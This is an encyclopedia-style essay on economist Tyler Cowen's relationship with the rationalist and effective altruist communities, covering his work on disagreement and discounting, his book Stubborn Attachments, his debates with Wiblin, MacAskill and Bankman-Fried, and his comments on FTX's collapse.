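# Tyler Cowen and the rationalist and effective altruist communities

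## Who the parties are and what their philosophies share

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has engaged with two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism, for about two decades. He shares their concern for people in the distant future and admires the talent they attract, but he disputes several of their methods and much of what they believe about artificial intelligence. According to his website, he holds a chair of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and heads the Mercatus Center, a research centre there. Since 2003 he has written the economics blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and he hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler.

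The rationalist community is made up of people around the blogs LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) who try to reason better by studying bias and probability. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, and acts on them. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. They therefore worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation's prospects.

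Cowen's tie to the rationalists began in his own department. Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. Yudkowsky left in early 2009 to found LessWrong. An entry on the EA Forum, the altruists' main discussion site, describes how his old posts became LessWrong's initial content. Cowen had been arguing with Hanson all along. He called his popular book *Discover Your Inner Economist* "an (attempted) rebuttal to Robin", according to a profile of Hanson on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

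Cowen also influenced people in these communities. Rob Wiblin, who joined Hanson's blog as a co-author in 2012, later became director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In a September 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, Wiblin credited Marginal Revolution with prompting his switch to economics as an undergraduate, though he added that perhaps it had only sped up the move. He guessed that he had spent thousands of hours reading the blog. This is one reader's courtesy to a writer he admired, but Wiblin was by then a prominent figure in EA.

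Cowen had just started a grant programme, Emergent Ventures, which he described to Wiblin as philanthropy for projects too weird, too small or too hard to measure for the large foundations. He makes the final decisions himself, without layers of approval. He turns down some good proposals because the applicants could find money elsewhere, which Wiblin recognised as EA's criterion of neglectedness. Wiblin said that effective altruists start with the problem, considering how large it is, whether anyone can solve it and how few people are trying, whereas Cowen starts with the person, as venture capitalists do, because he thinks any project will fail with the wrong person.

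### Cowen and Hanson on disagreement

Years before either blog existed, Cowen and Hanson were working on how you should respond when someone as clever and well informed as you disagrees with you, a question that became a staple of rationalist debate. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) starts from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann proved that two Bayesians, people who revise their probabilities by the standard rule as evidence comes in, cannot disagree if they have common priors and their opinions are common knowledge. They have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Their opinions are common knowledge if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

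Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with a speeding car. John and Mary both glimpse it and trade guesses about its age until neither guess changes any more. John ends at X years and Mary at Y. In every possible situation where the two would be mutually aware of exactly these estimates, John has some good reason for saying X, so he would still say X if he knew only that he was in one of those situations. Mary would likewise say Y if she knew only that. But the two would then have identical information, and with common priors they must give identical answers, so X equals Y.

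Real people still disagree. Cowen and Hanson found that loosening most of Aumann's assumptions does not justify these disagreements, with the exception of common priors. They explain the disagreements by a built-in belief each of us starts with, that he reasons better than others do. We condemn this self-flattery in other people, so by our own standards most of our disagreements are "dishonest". Here the word means breaking a rule of reasoning that one holds others to, usually through self-deception, and does not imply lying.

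Cowen and Hanson then asked how many people could be free of the fault. If a fraction *f* of *N* people are honest truth-seekers without it, and each person has *C* long conversations with random others, about *f*²*CN*/2 pairs should find each other and stop disagreeing in this way. With two billion people, one truth-seeker in ten thousand and a hundred conversations each, there should be a thousand such pairs. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, except in fan-like or cult-like relationships. They concluded that nobody has much reason to think they are one of these few truth-seekers, and they did not explain how to become one.

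The first version of the paper dates from April 2001, and its acknowledgements include Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who became a leading writer on existential risk. This shows only that they had commented on a draft, but the contact came well before the movements took their present form. When Yudkowsky wrote about the same puzzle in "The Modesty Argument" in December 2006, he referred commenters to the paper, and the LessWrong Wiki lists it among its references on disagreement. Rationalists could read the paper as describing the task ahead of them. It can equally well be read as a warning that no one may be able to accomplish that task, and Cowen's later doubts about claims to neutrality follow that reading.

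### Why future welfare counts in full

Cowen's common ground with longtermists is older still. In *Against the social discount rate* (1992), he and the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued against economists' practice of counting benefits to society for less the further in the future they occur. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to shape modern thinking about future generations.

A standard formula named after Frank Ramsey splits the discount rate into two parts: *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. The first part, *δ*, is pure time preference, which discounts welfare merely because it comes later. In the second, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Cowen accepts discounting money, as a firm should when weighing a cash flow thirty years away, but he objects to *δ* and to applying any such rate to lives and well-being.

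The objection is clearest over long periods, because discounting compounds. At 5 percent a year, a harm today counts about 39 billion times (1.05⁵⁰⁰) as much as the same harm 500 years from now. A planner who discounted deaths at that rate would have to treat one death now as worse than 38 billion deaths in 500 years, several times the world's present population. A lower rate gives a smaller number, but the result is still odd, since even at 1 percent one death now outweighs more than 140 deaths in 500 years.

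Defenders of discounting usually appeal to uncertainty, returns on investment, or the greater wealth our descendants will probably have, all of which tend to come with time. In *Energy policy and the further future*, Parfit (1983) had already answered that each of these deserves its own adjustment. On his view, we should discount an unlikely event for being unlikely, whatever its date. We should count the returns on money that can be reinvested, but nobody can reinvest a clean environment or a person's health. Greater wealth makes an extra dollar matter less to our descendants, but it gives us no reason to care less whether they are killed.

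A harder objection comes from partiality, the favouring of one's own. Parents may put their children first, so perhaps we may put our own generation ahead of remote ones. Cowen and Parfit replied that this would justify discounting by kinship rather than by date. Even longtermists have not settled the question. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Mogensen grants that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate of pure time preference, but suggests that they may have reached agreement by neglecting reasons based on partiality.

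Cowen applied the argument to politics in *Policy implications of zero discounting* (Cowen 2004), and he was still making it in 2018, when he gave Wiblin an example about astronauts. A crew that travels at close to the speed of light will return in the far future, having aged very little. Cowen thought it absurd to take less care of their lives because we launched them faster. Wiblin agreed with him about discounting, as most effective altruists would.

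### The argument of Stubborn Attachments

In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018 after about twenty years of work, Cowen considers what follows if the future counts in full. Hanson (2018), in a post of the same name, summarized the book in two claims: we should care much more about people in the distant future, and promoting long-run growth is a robust way of helping them. In his own summary in *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen (2019) adds absolute human rights as a limit, naming them and sustainable economic growth as the two things to hold on to stubbornly.

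Cowen starts with a problem that had made economists reluctant to make moral judgments. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and there is no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. He argues that societies are easy to compare when one is much richer than the other. Nearly everyone would rather live in today's Denmark than in the Denmark of 1930. If much richer societies are better, we can endorse whatever reliably leads to them, and over long periods that means a higher rate of growth.

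Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in income. Over a century, growth of 1 percent a year multiplies income by 2.7, while 2 percent multiplies it by 7.2. In the essay that opens *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's symposium on the book, Cowen writes that the United States would have had Mexico's living standard in 1990 if it had grown one percentage point a year more slowly since 1870.

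Cowen's measure of growth, which he calls "wealth plus" in the book, includes leisure and the state of the environment as well as GDP. He is not a utilitarian, because he doesn't judge actions only by the total welfare they produce. He values beauty, justice and discovery in their own right, and he believes that rights forbid some acts outright, even acts that would speed growth. He says little about which rights these are. When Wiblin pressed him, he called them "a kind of placeholder" and based them on the intuition that some acts are too horrible.

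The theory asks surprisingly little of individuals. Most people serve growth by working hard, saving, raising children well and being loyal to friends and family. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire EA, asks the well-off for far greater sacrifices. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, found Cowen's result suspicious. She argued in Cato Unbound that he starts from a premise more radical than Singer's, equal weight for everyone who will ever live, and ends up telling people to carry on as they are. Cowen protested that he wants to shift spending from the old to the young, and that most people should give up alcohol and donate a tenth of their income. Callard pointed out that the last two demands do not appear in the book. Cowen returned to the point in Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019), objecting that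 nothing suggests the status quo already maximises sustainable growth. He is right, but much of her complaint still applies because the book gives few specifics on how to raise the growth rate.

Cowen's philosophical writing is good evidence of his premises. He defended zero discounting in print in 1992, 2004 and 2018, for different readers and against named objections. The writing offers little evidence of what he thinks of the movements that share this premise. The symposium essay has a short paragraph on EA, in which he calls himself a fan, complains that EA discussions pay too little attention to growth, and says he hopes to "revise and improve" EA. Someone who read only his philosophy would take him for a friendly reformer and would learn nothing about his opinion of EA's leaders, institutions or ways of thinking.

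### Growth or survival

Cowen and longtermists share a premise but disagree about which policies follow from it. Wiblin asked Cowen why people should work on making welfare rise faster rather than on making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that "sustainable" growth already covers the second task, and that growth and stability usually come together, since poor societies get conquered or fail to cope with drought. If the United States stopped growing, he expected that some free countries would collapse or fall under foreign rule, and that there would be less money for science that might, for instance, stop an asteroid.

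Wiblin granted that stagnation is dangerous but doubted that ever faster growth adds ever more safety. He noted that people already have strong private reasons to make the economy grow, so an altruist might do more good by working on risks that nobody earns money by reducing. He also worried that technology was outrunning the wisdom of those who use it, and cited Stalin's Soviet Union, where rapid growth helped produce a nuclear standoff. Cowen replied that Soviet growth had also helped beat the Nazis. As for wisdom, he thought institutions were improving faster than technology. He guessed that perhaps one percentage point of the world's nearly 5 percent annual growth came from new technology, and much of the rest from better management and institutions. But a country can have well-run companies without having a government that can handle dangerous weapons, which was what worried Wiblin.

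William MacAskill, an Oxford-trained philosopher and perhaps EA's intellectual leader, put a deeper objection to Cowen in the July 2022 Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. He argued that growth has to level off at some point. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, output would rise by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁶, yet there are only about 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth. Each atom would have to yield about ten billion billion times what the whole world produces today. If a plateau is coming anyway, faster growth only gets us there sooner, whereas whether humanity survives and which values guide it will matter for as long as the future lasts.

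By rough arithmetic, the value of faster growth relative to lower extinction risk depends heavily on whether welfare levels off. Suppose a policy brings every future level of welfare forward by ten years. If welfare soon levels off and stays flat for a million years, the policy adds the equivalent of at most ten years at the plateau, while cutting the risk of early extinction by one percentage point adds 10,000 such years on average. If welfare instead grows by 2 percent a year until the end, the same policy raises total future welfare by about 22 percent, while the cut in risk is worth only about one percent of that total.

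In 2018, Cowen was asked whether welfare would eventually level off. He said the world would end first, and he doubted that humans would ever leave the galaxy. A shorter future weakens the case for putting survival above everything else. But he also thought that human life could become perhaps twice as good as it is now, not a hundred times better, and that progress after that would mostly mean more happy people. That view is hard to reconcile with centuries of compounding welfare per person.

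Cowen's better argument does not depend on endless growth. He told MacAskill that growth today builds better institutions, and that countries with poor growth records lack the institutions to fight off a real threat to humanity. MacAskill called this a different argument and partly accepted it. He agreed that because the future is so hard to predict, it makes sense to keep promoting things with a good record, such as innovation, democracy and trust, and that at some margin longtermism turns into building a flourishing society. But he still thought people who target particular risks could probably do better.

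The dispute became practical when Wiblin described someone choosing between work on growth and work on preventing a great-power war. Wiblin would nearly always recommend preventing war, because so few people work on it. Cowen called nuclear weapons the number one issue and said he would be keen to fund good ideas through Emergent Ventures. But he did not know what most people could do about nuclear weapons, whereas he thought almost anyone could do something for growth.

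In 2018, Cowen and effective altruists differed in emphasis, and they had once differed less. Cowen told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had contained "much, much more on existential risk". He said he cut this material over several years, starting when the judge Richard Posner published a book on catastrophes and continuing as effective altruists and others covered the same ground. "I never repudiated any of the ideas," he said. He endorsed most of what effective altruists had written about existential risk, but had come to think that growth was the cause people underrated.

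## Cowen's criticisms in interviews and talks

While Cowen was finishing *Stubborn Attachments*, he was telling interviewers what he thought of the movements that shared the book's premise about the future. Most of these remarks date from 2017 to 2022. They are sharper than his philosophical writing, and he often made them to the people he was criticising.

### Rationalists as one culture among many

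On his podcast in 2017, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Cowen for a quick opinion of the rationality community. Klein meant LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, Robin Hanson, the writer Julia Galef and sometimes the George Mason economist Bryan Caplan. In the passage that Cowen posted as *Excerpt from my chat with Ezra*, he said that he reads and enjoys them all, but would approve of them much more if they called themselves "the irrationality community". He called their outlook "just another kind of religion". He saw nothing wrong with that, but he objected strongly to the idea that theirs was the true, objective vantage point. He thought their outlook was very culturally specific, and said travel teaches people to notice such things.

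When Cowen calls the rationalist community a religion, he means it less harshly than most critics would. In January 2017, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler*, he told Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, that he is a nonbeliever who regards religion as valuable cultural capital and wants society to have more of it. He objects to the rationalists' claim to neutrality, a doubt that goes back to his 2004 paper with Hanson.

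Galef replied in *Contra Tyler, on "Is rationality a religion?"* that everyone is overconfident and assumes their own ethos is correct. She said rationalists at least ask for criticism, admit uncertainty and spell out the premises behind their moral views, which she almost never sees other people do. Caplan went further in *What's Wrong With the Rationality Community*, on his blog, Bet On It. He wrote that the community's two fundamentals, Bayesian reasoning and an acute awareness of psychological bias, do provide "the one true, objective vantage point", and he thought its views more likely to be true than those of any other community he knew.

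But Caplan also thought that most rationalists had two blind spots: they cling to utilitarian ethics despite well-known counterexamples, and they take science-fiction scenarios such as hostile AI far too seriously. Hanson objected on Twitter that calling a scenario weird only repeats that you find it unlikely. Caplan attributed both blind spots to aesthetics, saying that logical people enjoy one-sentence theories and carefully constructed scenarios. His explanation gives Cowen's criticism considerable support, because if a shared taste influences what a group believes, its outlook is culturally specific even when its method is sound.

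Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, linked to Cowen's remarks at the top of *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that the stock criticisms of a field are usually ones its own members made long ago. People who lecture economists about human irrationality, for example, are repeating a point that economists themselves raised. Rationalists, likewise, try to call themselves "aspiring rationalists", and many keep public lists of their mistakes. Alexander himself had reviewed books about earlier movements that tried to rebuild society on reason and failed. He expected rationalists to make horrendous mistakes too, but new ones. However, he was answering an imaginary critic who thinks rationalists claim to be perfectly rational, and Cowen had not said they claim this. Alexander also wrote that rationalists are no more a religion than everything else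 is, which Cowen could have accepted.

Galef and Alexander describe good habits, but neither offers evidence that these habits lead to truer beliefs or better choices. In a 2020 interview with Lydia Laurenson for New Modality, excerpted in Mosaic, a magazine of Jewish ideas, Cowen said he wanted someone to study how rationally self-described rationalists make decisions in their romantic and personal lives. He suspected that they would come out slightly below average. He had no data for this, but he believed that tradition contains wisdom people can use without being able to justify it, and he thought rationalists had not absorbed the point. He had once concluded that rabbis were the most rational class of people he knew, because they constantly have to help people solve problems. Cowen is not Jewish and does not believe in God, so he was rating the rabbis' practical judgment rather than their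 theology.

### What he admires in effective altruism

Cowen gave his fullest assessment of EA on 15 December 2022, a month after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by EA's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. The assessment came in *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), an online talk for CEPPA, an ethics centre at the University of St Andrews. He began with two reasons for considering EA strongly positive on balance. First, it attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew of, by a considerable margin. At Emergent Ventures, he had noticed that the smartest and most successful applicants often had connections to EA. Second, he thought traditional charity was so badly conceived and run that any movement demanding better was welcome, whether or not one agreed with all its answers.

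Cowen's evidence about talent is biased because Emergent Ventures draws people who already follow him and his blog shares many readers with EA. But MacAskill had also noticed EA's appeal to talented people. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler to explain it without saying that effective altruists were simply right, MacAskill suggested that altruism is partly a luxury good, since people who do well in education usually feel financially secure and are freer to think about others. He added that EA offers them questions that are intellectually interesting and bear on what they should do with their lives.

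Cowen had reservations about EA from the start, even as he praised it. He told Collison in 2017 that EA was overrated by people who know what it is and underrated by everyone else. He said that if donors have to be rational in one culturally specific way, they will end up giving less. He also saw too much "pretense of knowledge" in the movement. Effective altruists were quite sure that a rich graduate should not give a million dollars to Harvard, but Cowen was unsure. He saw Harvard as a cluster of creativity that keeps reproducing itself, despite its inequality and huge endowment. MacAskill later told him that universities produce enormous value and that gifts to them are not the ones EA should criticise most, but that a donor who wants to promote research can usually find something more focused than Harvard's general funds.

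Cowen still defended EA at St Andrews after the movement's worst month. Peter Hartree reports in *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)* that Cowen praised it in the question session as a valuable package of truths, half-truths and "generative mistakes". In this view, small extremist communities can be very useful if they are extreme in the right ways and do not grow too big.

### The limits of impartiality

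Cowen's central philosophical disagreement with EA is over impartiality, the principle of giving everyone's welfare equal weight, however distant they are. He accepts it "at the margin", an economist's phrase for small changes from the current situation. He said at St Andrews that virtually all individuals and all governments favour their own side far too much, so in practice effective altruists are right whenever they ask for more impartiality. But he rejects impartiality as a principle that holds without limit. He thinks that if a comparison is big or strange enough, nobody can answer it without taking a side.

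Cowen likes to use aliens to make this point. In the July 2022 interview, MacAskill said it was a toss-up whether a civilisation descended from humans would be better than one descended from aliens. Cowen offered to bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war between the two. MacAskill replied that he gives some weight to an impartial moral view and some to a partial one, so he somewhat favours humans. But he said he would not take a 50-50 risk of wiping out both species to improve humanity's chances.

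At St Andrews, Cowen retold the story with aliens who were coming to enslave or kill us and take our resources. The question for MacAskill was now whether he would fight or first calculate whether the aliens would be happier with the resources. Cowen said that MacAskill had no answer, which is unfair given MacAskill's actual reply. The new version is also weaker, because someone who thinks that rights forbid slavery and murder, as Cowen does, can side with the humans against the aggressors without favouring our species. To isolate partiality, Cowen would have to make humans the invaders, and then it is far from obvious that we should fight for them. He also moves quickly from the psychological claim that people cannot help taking sides to the moral claim that ethics must allow it.

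His second example is the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit made famous. If total well-being is what matters, then for any population of people with superb lives, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Cowen compared 200 billion people who live as richly as Goethe or Beethoven with many trillions who hear a little muzak, eat a spoonful of potatoes and die. If each of the rich lives is worth 1,000 units and each of the muzak-and-potatoes lives is worth one, then more than 200 trillion of the second kind would outweigh the 200 billion rich lives.

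Most people resist this result, and Cowen thinks no one has solved the problem. He responds that creatures with such lives would not be human in any sense we understand, so the comparison is between two species, and no single unit of welfare covers both. In his view, we simply prefer the recognisably human side. Hartree connects this position to Cowen's 1996 article on the repugnant conclusion.

Cowen also values the possibility of a future in which trillions of people, or digital copies of people, fill the galaxy, but he doubts that anyone can calculate the expected value of a world so unlike ours. This limits what follows from his rejection of discounting, because he thinks that if our descendants become different enough from us, there is no common scale on which to count them.

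Cowen believes that people do far too little for animals and that this is terrible. When he meets an effective altruist for a meal, he picks an Indian restaurant because he assumes there is at least an even chance that the person is vegetarian or vegan. But he denies that anyone can add up human and animal well-being to work out the best total for the planet. Eight billion people already use about half of all habitable land for farming, and solar panels will need more land. He said that any world with billions of humans will involve something close to the extermination of many species, and that humans will not give up their land to cockroaches just because more of them would fit on it. He admitted that he had no theory of how far this was justified.

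MacAskill's strongest reply in the interview was about how far to follow moral reasoning, which he called a "train to crazy town". It starts from common sense and moves by plausible steps toward conclusions that seem mad. One late stop is the idea that any tiny chance of creating infinite value, in heaven for example, should outweigh every finite good. MacAskill gets off before that, but Cowen urged him to get off at stop 2 instead of stop 17. Cowen considers utilitarianism a mid-scale theory that works for questions such as rent control and tariffs, but fails both for how to live one's own life and for the fate of all nature.

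MacAskill found this ad hoc. If ten lives count for more than one, he asked, does that reasoning stop working at a thousand lives, a million, or a billion? He saw no obvious difference in kind between these scales. He would rather look for a specific fault in how expected value theory handles tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. Cowen pointed out that the repugnant conclusion involves no probabilities. MacAskill agreed, but said that every moral theory, utilitarian or not, has to explain when it is good to bring a new person into existence. He added that philosophers have formally proved that every such explanation has very counterintuitive results, so Cowen could escape them only by giving up on moral consistency in general, not just utilitarianism. MacAskill considers the repugnant conclusion the least bad of these results.

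Cowen more or less accepts that drawback, since he thinks moral reasoning has limits. A boundary can also be real without being sharp, like the one between a hill and a mountain. But unless he says roughly where the boundary is, his view doesn't help much with cases in between, such as how much of a charity budget should go to helping chickens.

### Betting the world at 51 percent

Cowen's best-known challenge to effective altruists is a bet that he put to Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. He felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means considering only expected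 value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), regardless of how widely the outcomes vary.

Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. One round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player accepts. If he wins, he faces the same choice with more at stake, and accepts again. After ten rounds, expected value has risen 22 percent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). But anything survives only if the player wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. All of the expected value comes from that case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. If the player never stops, expected value grows without limit while the chance that anyone is left falls toward zero.

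Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths were in separate universes, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, making the prize worth less than it seemed. Once that was settled, he went along with the hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence, a reference to an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried said not necessarily, because it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". When Cowen asked if any implication of utilitarianism struck him as plainly wrong, he named none, though he admitted that infinite quantities confused him because ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on them. Infinities don't explain the problem with this bet, which is already serious after ten rounds, when every quantity is still finite.

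Six months later, Cowen told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried had wanted to "bite that bullet". Cowen's wording was blunter than anything Bankman-Fried had said in reply to the bet. MacAskill said that he would not trade one galaxy full of bliss for an even chance of filling all 20 billion galaxies within reach, but he struggled to justify refusing. One could say that extra value matters less as the total grows, but that would imply that the world is already close to the best possible, which he thought was hard to defend.

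Refusing the bet becomes harder to justify as the odds improve. If losing everything counts as zero, refusing a single 51 percent bet makes sense as long as a second Earth would add less than 96 percent of the value of the first, which is a modest claim. MacAskill said that he would at least want better odds than 51 percent, so Cowen offered him 90 percent, played 200 times. Refusing even the first of those rounds on the same grounds requires believing that a second Earth would add less than about 11 percent. Accepting all 200 rounds multiplies expected value by about 10⁵¹ and leaves about one chance in 1.4 billion that anything survives.

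Cowen answered that "no way" should anyone take the bet. He attributed the refusal to our partiality toward ourselves, and did not expect any theory to resolve the matter neatly. The bet is a strong argument against maximising expected value without limit, but it is weaker support for partiality, because someone who cared equally about humans, animals and aliens could still refuse to risk all of them on a coin toss.

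### Optimisation, politics and religion

Near the end of the MacAskill interview, Cowen said perhaps his biggest difference with EA was one of emphasis. He believes that most of what makes the world better comes from culture, which is messy and hard to steer, and that effective altruists keep discussing how many chickens are worth a cow. He would rather they thought about the quality of institutions and management everywhere.

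MacAskill surprised him by largely agreeing. He said that a movement full of people trained in science and technology will lean toward technical fixes and neglect "mushy things, like institutions and culture". Reading history had persuaded him that culture matters enormously, and he now saw EA itself as a cultural innovation, comparable to the habit of experiment that drove the scientific revolution. But he argued that some social problems do have technical solutions, such as early-warning systems against engineered pandemics. He also said that wanting to do the most good does not require pursuing a metric, so he considered that part of the criticism a bit of a straw man.

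Cowen and MacAskill had already argued about gifts to the opera. Cowen thought that a network of opera houses performing *The Magic Flute* and *Fidelio* keeps ideals of liberty alive, and that the return is very high, though he would never be able to measure it. MacAskill wanted at least an upper bound on how many people one more performance could reach and how much it could change what they go on to do. Cowen conceded that no single performance matters much. MacAskill replied that in that case opera already has enough money, just as one more vote is wasted on a candidate who is certain to win. His reasoning holds for the next donor, but if donors deserted the opera, the next gift would start to matter again, and somebody would have to notice that this had changed.

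Cowen worries about what he calls legibility, the demand that donors give reasons that others can check and reproduce. At St Andrews, he called this demand healthy at the margin, but he thinks a great many important moral decisions will never be legible because they involve some partiality. He also accused MacAskill and Nick Bostrom of a "rah-rah" attitude to philosophy, as if it could settle every decision. Cowen treats philosophy as one input alongside economics, history, management, ordinary prudence and the advice of friends.

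He was just as doubtful about EA's future as a movement. "Demographics is destiny", he said, meaning that a movement comes to resemble the people who join it, whatever its founding texts say. His example was libertarianism, which had Robert Nozick's sophisticated philosophy but was shaped by its members, many of them nerdy white men or rural gun owners with grudges against authority. He therefore asked what the "stupider version" of EA will look like. American effective altruists are young, educated, coastal and socially conscious, much like Democratic Party supporters, so Cowen predicted that the movement would become a branch of Democratic thinking that makes philanthropy a bit more global and a bit more effective.

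Cowen had raised a version of this with MacAskill in July, when he asked whether EA would drift left as the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had. MacAskill acknowledged that effective altruists tend to be very socially liberal and economically moderate, but expected inertia to keep them there. Cowen gave no date for his prediction, which makes it hard to test. One later sign supports Cowen's prediction. In *The World Keeps Spinning Faster* (2026), a blogger at Economist Writing Every Day guessed, without data on recruits, that the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists could turn EA into "something you can do to oppose Trump".

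Cowen's remedy was for effective altruists to learn from religion. In 2022 he spoke with the journalist Kelsey Piper at the movement's conference in Washington, in a session recorded in EA Global's *Fireside chat*. According to an attendee's notes on Economist Writing Every Day, which are not presented as exact, he told the audience to be political independents and "voluntary social conservatives" who behave like Mormons. He later explained that he mainly meant marrying young and not drinking. The economist David Henderson summarised the session for Econlib and found the case against alcohol better than he had expected, because people who abstain also support those around them who handle drink badly. Cowen announced the video in Marginal Revolution's *My EA fireside chat with Kelsey Piper, on Effective Altruism* (2023) and noted that he had recorded it before Bankman-Fried's fall.

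At St Andrews, he described giving similar advice to an EA group. He was struck by people's shock rather than their disagreement, as if they had never heard the idea. Afterwards a woman whispered to him that she was a social conservative and an effective altruist, and asked him not to tell anyone. This is only one anecdote, but it fits MacAskill's own description of the movement's politics.

Cowen added that he is "always like a troll" when he talks to such groups. He said he does this on purpose but never says anything he doesn't believe. If so, these recordings are good evidence of his views but not of how much weight he gives them, because he picks points that will unsettle his audience. He told Collison's audience at Stripe that he was a big fan of EA "in a public sense", and he recommended the Mormons to effective altruists. The habit has also lost him some readers. Hartree wrote that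 people in Oxford's EA circles dismiss Cowen's later work because of his style, and that more than five of them did not know he had written a paper with Parfit, though they should have.

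## His comments on FTX and foreign aid, and the replies

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen judged events within days, with far less time to reflect than he had for a book or lecture. His posts on the fall of FTX in November 2022 and on American foreign aid in May 2025 both drew sharp replies from people in the movements he was discussing.

Bankman-Fried had founded both FTX and Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency on its own account. Levine (2026), in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, remembers FTX as a wildly lucrative business that inexperienced young people ran sloppily from luxury apartments in the Bahamas. In early November 2022, a news report cast doubt on Alameda's finances, the rival exchange Binance announced it would sell its holding of FTX's own token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Binance agreed in principle to buy most of FTX, then backed out, citing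 reports that FTX had mishandled customer funds. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to MercatorNet's *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?*, the company had been worth $32 billion at the start of the month and now owed about $8 billion.

The FTX Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker that Bankman-Fried financed, collapsed with the exchange. The fund had committed more than $160 million in grants that year. Its team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants.

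### Before the collapse

Cowen had treated Bankman-Fried warmly. In March 2022, he announced their episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in a post titled *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried*. Cowen often uses "excellent" on his blog, so the word means little, but the interview was friendly too. He introduced Bankman-Fried as perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away, and asked what "extra factor X" had made him better at trading than other clever, hard-working people. When they discussed what was holding EA back, Cowen suggested that many effective altruists would do well enough as the seventeenth employee of an organisation but could not drive a project as Bankman-Fried did.

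Cowen did ask Bankman-Fried one question that looks shrewd in hindsight. He said that nearly every institution contains hidden leverage, meaning borrowing that doesn't show up as borrowing, and that you don't understand an institution until you have found it. He asked where it lay in decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a public blockchain handle lending and trading. Bankman-Fried compared crypto to the banks before 2008, when private contracts went unreported and nobody knew the total leverage. He thought private deals between crypto firms contained some "dubiously accounted-for leverage". He said DeFi was more open because anyone could read the code, though lenders might accept as collateral a coin that rested on other risky assets. Cowen asked whether anyone was actually watching. Bankman-Fried replied "Halfheartedly", then allowed that some people might be watching properly.

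The question was a good one, but it was about DeFi, and the missing money was at FTX, an ordinary company with private books. Cowen had named both FTX and Alameda in his first sentences, but he never asked how Bankman-Fried kept FTX, which held customers' money, separate from Alameda, a trading firm that could use it. Cowen is not known to have warned publicly about FTX before it collapsed. When it did, he reposted the discussion of leverage on his blog and did not claim to have foreseen the collapse.

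### The threat that the Future Fund missed

Days after the bankruptcy, Cowen drew a lesson for longtermists in a three-paragraph post, *A simple point about existential risk*. He observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, though they were "as close to it as one could possibly be". He therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risk in general, where the systems are far more complex and distant. He added that many real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, so he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than fine-tune predictions.

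Effective altruists objected first to the wording. They use "existential risk" to mean a threat to humanity, so applying it to the end of a grantmaking fund is a play on words. Scott Alexander mocked reasoning like Cowen's with an invented news story about a climatologist wounded in a mass shooting. The reporter asks why anyone should trust the climatologist's forecasts for the year 2200 when he could not foresee a shooting in his own neighbourhood.

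The parody's comparison is too favorable to the fund. A climatologist claims to understand the climate and has no special duty to predict crime, but longtermists claim a broader skill at noticing neglected dangers and preparing for them. The Future Fund's work also depended on its money, and by its staff's own reasoning, losing that money made humanity less safe. A closer comparison would be a flood research institute that builds its headquarters on a flood plain and buys no insurance. You might still trust its river models while reasonably questioning its judgment.

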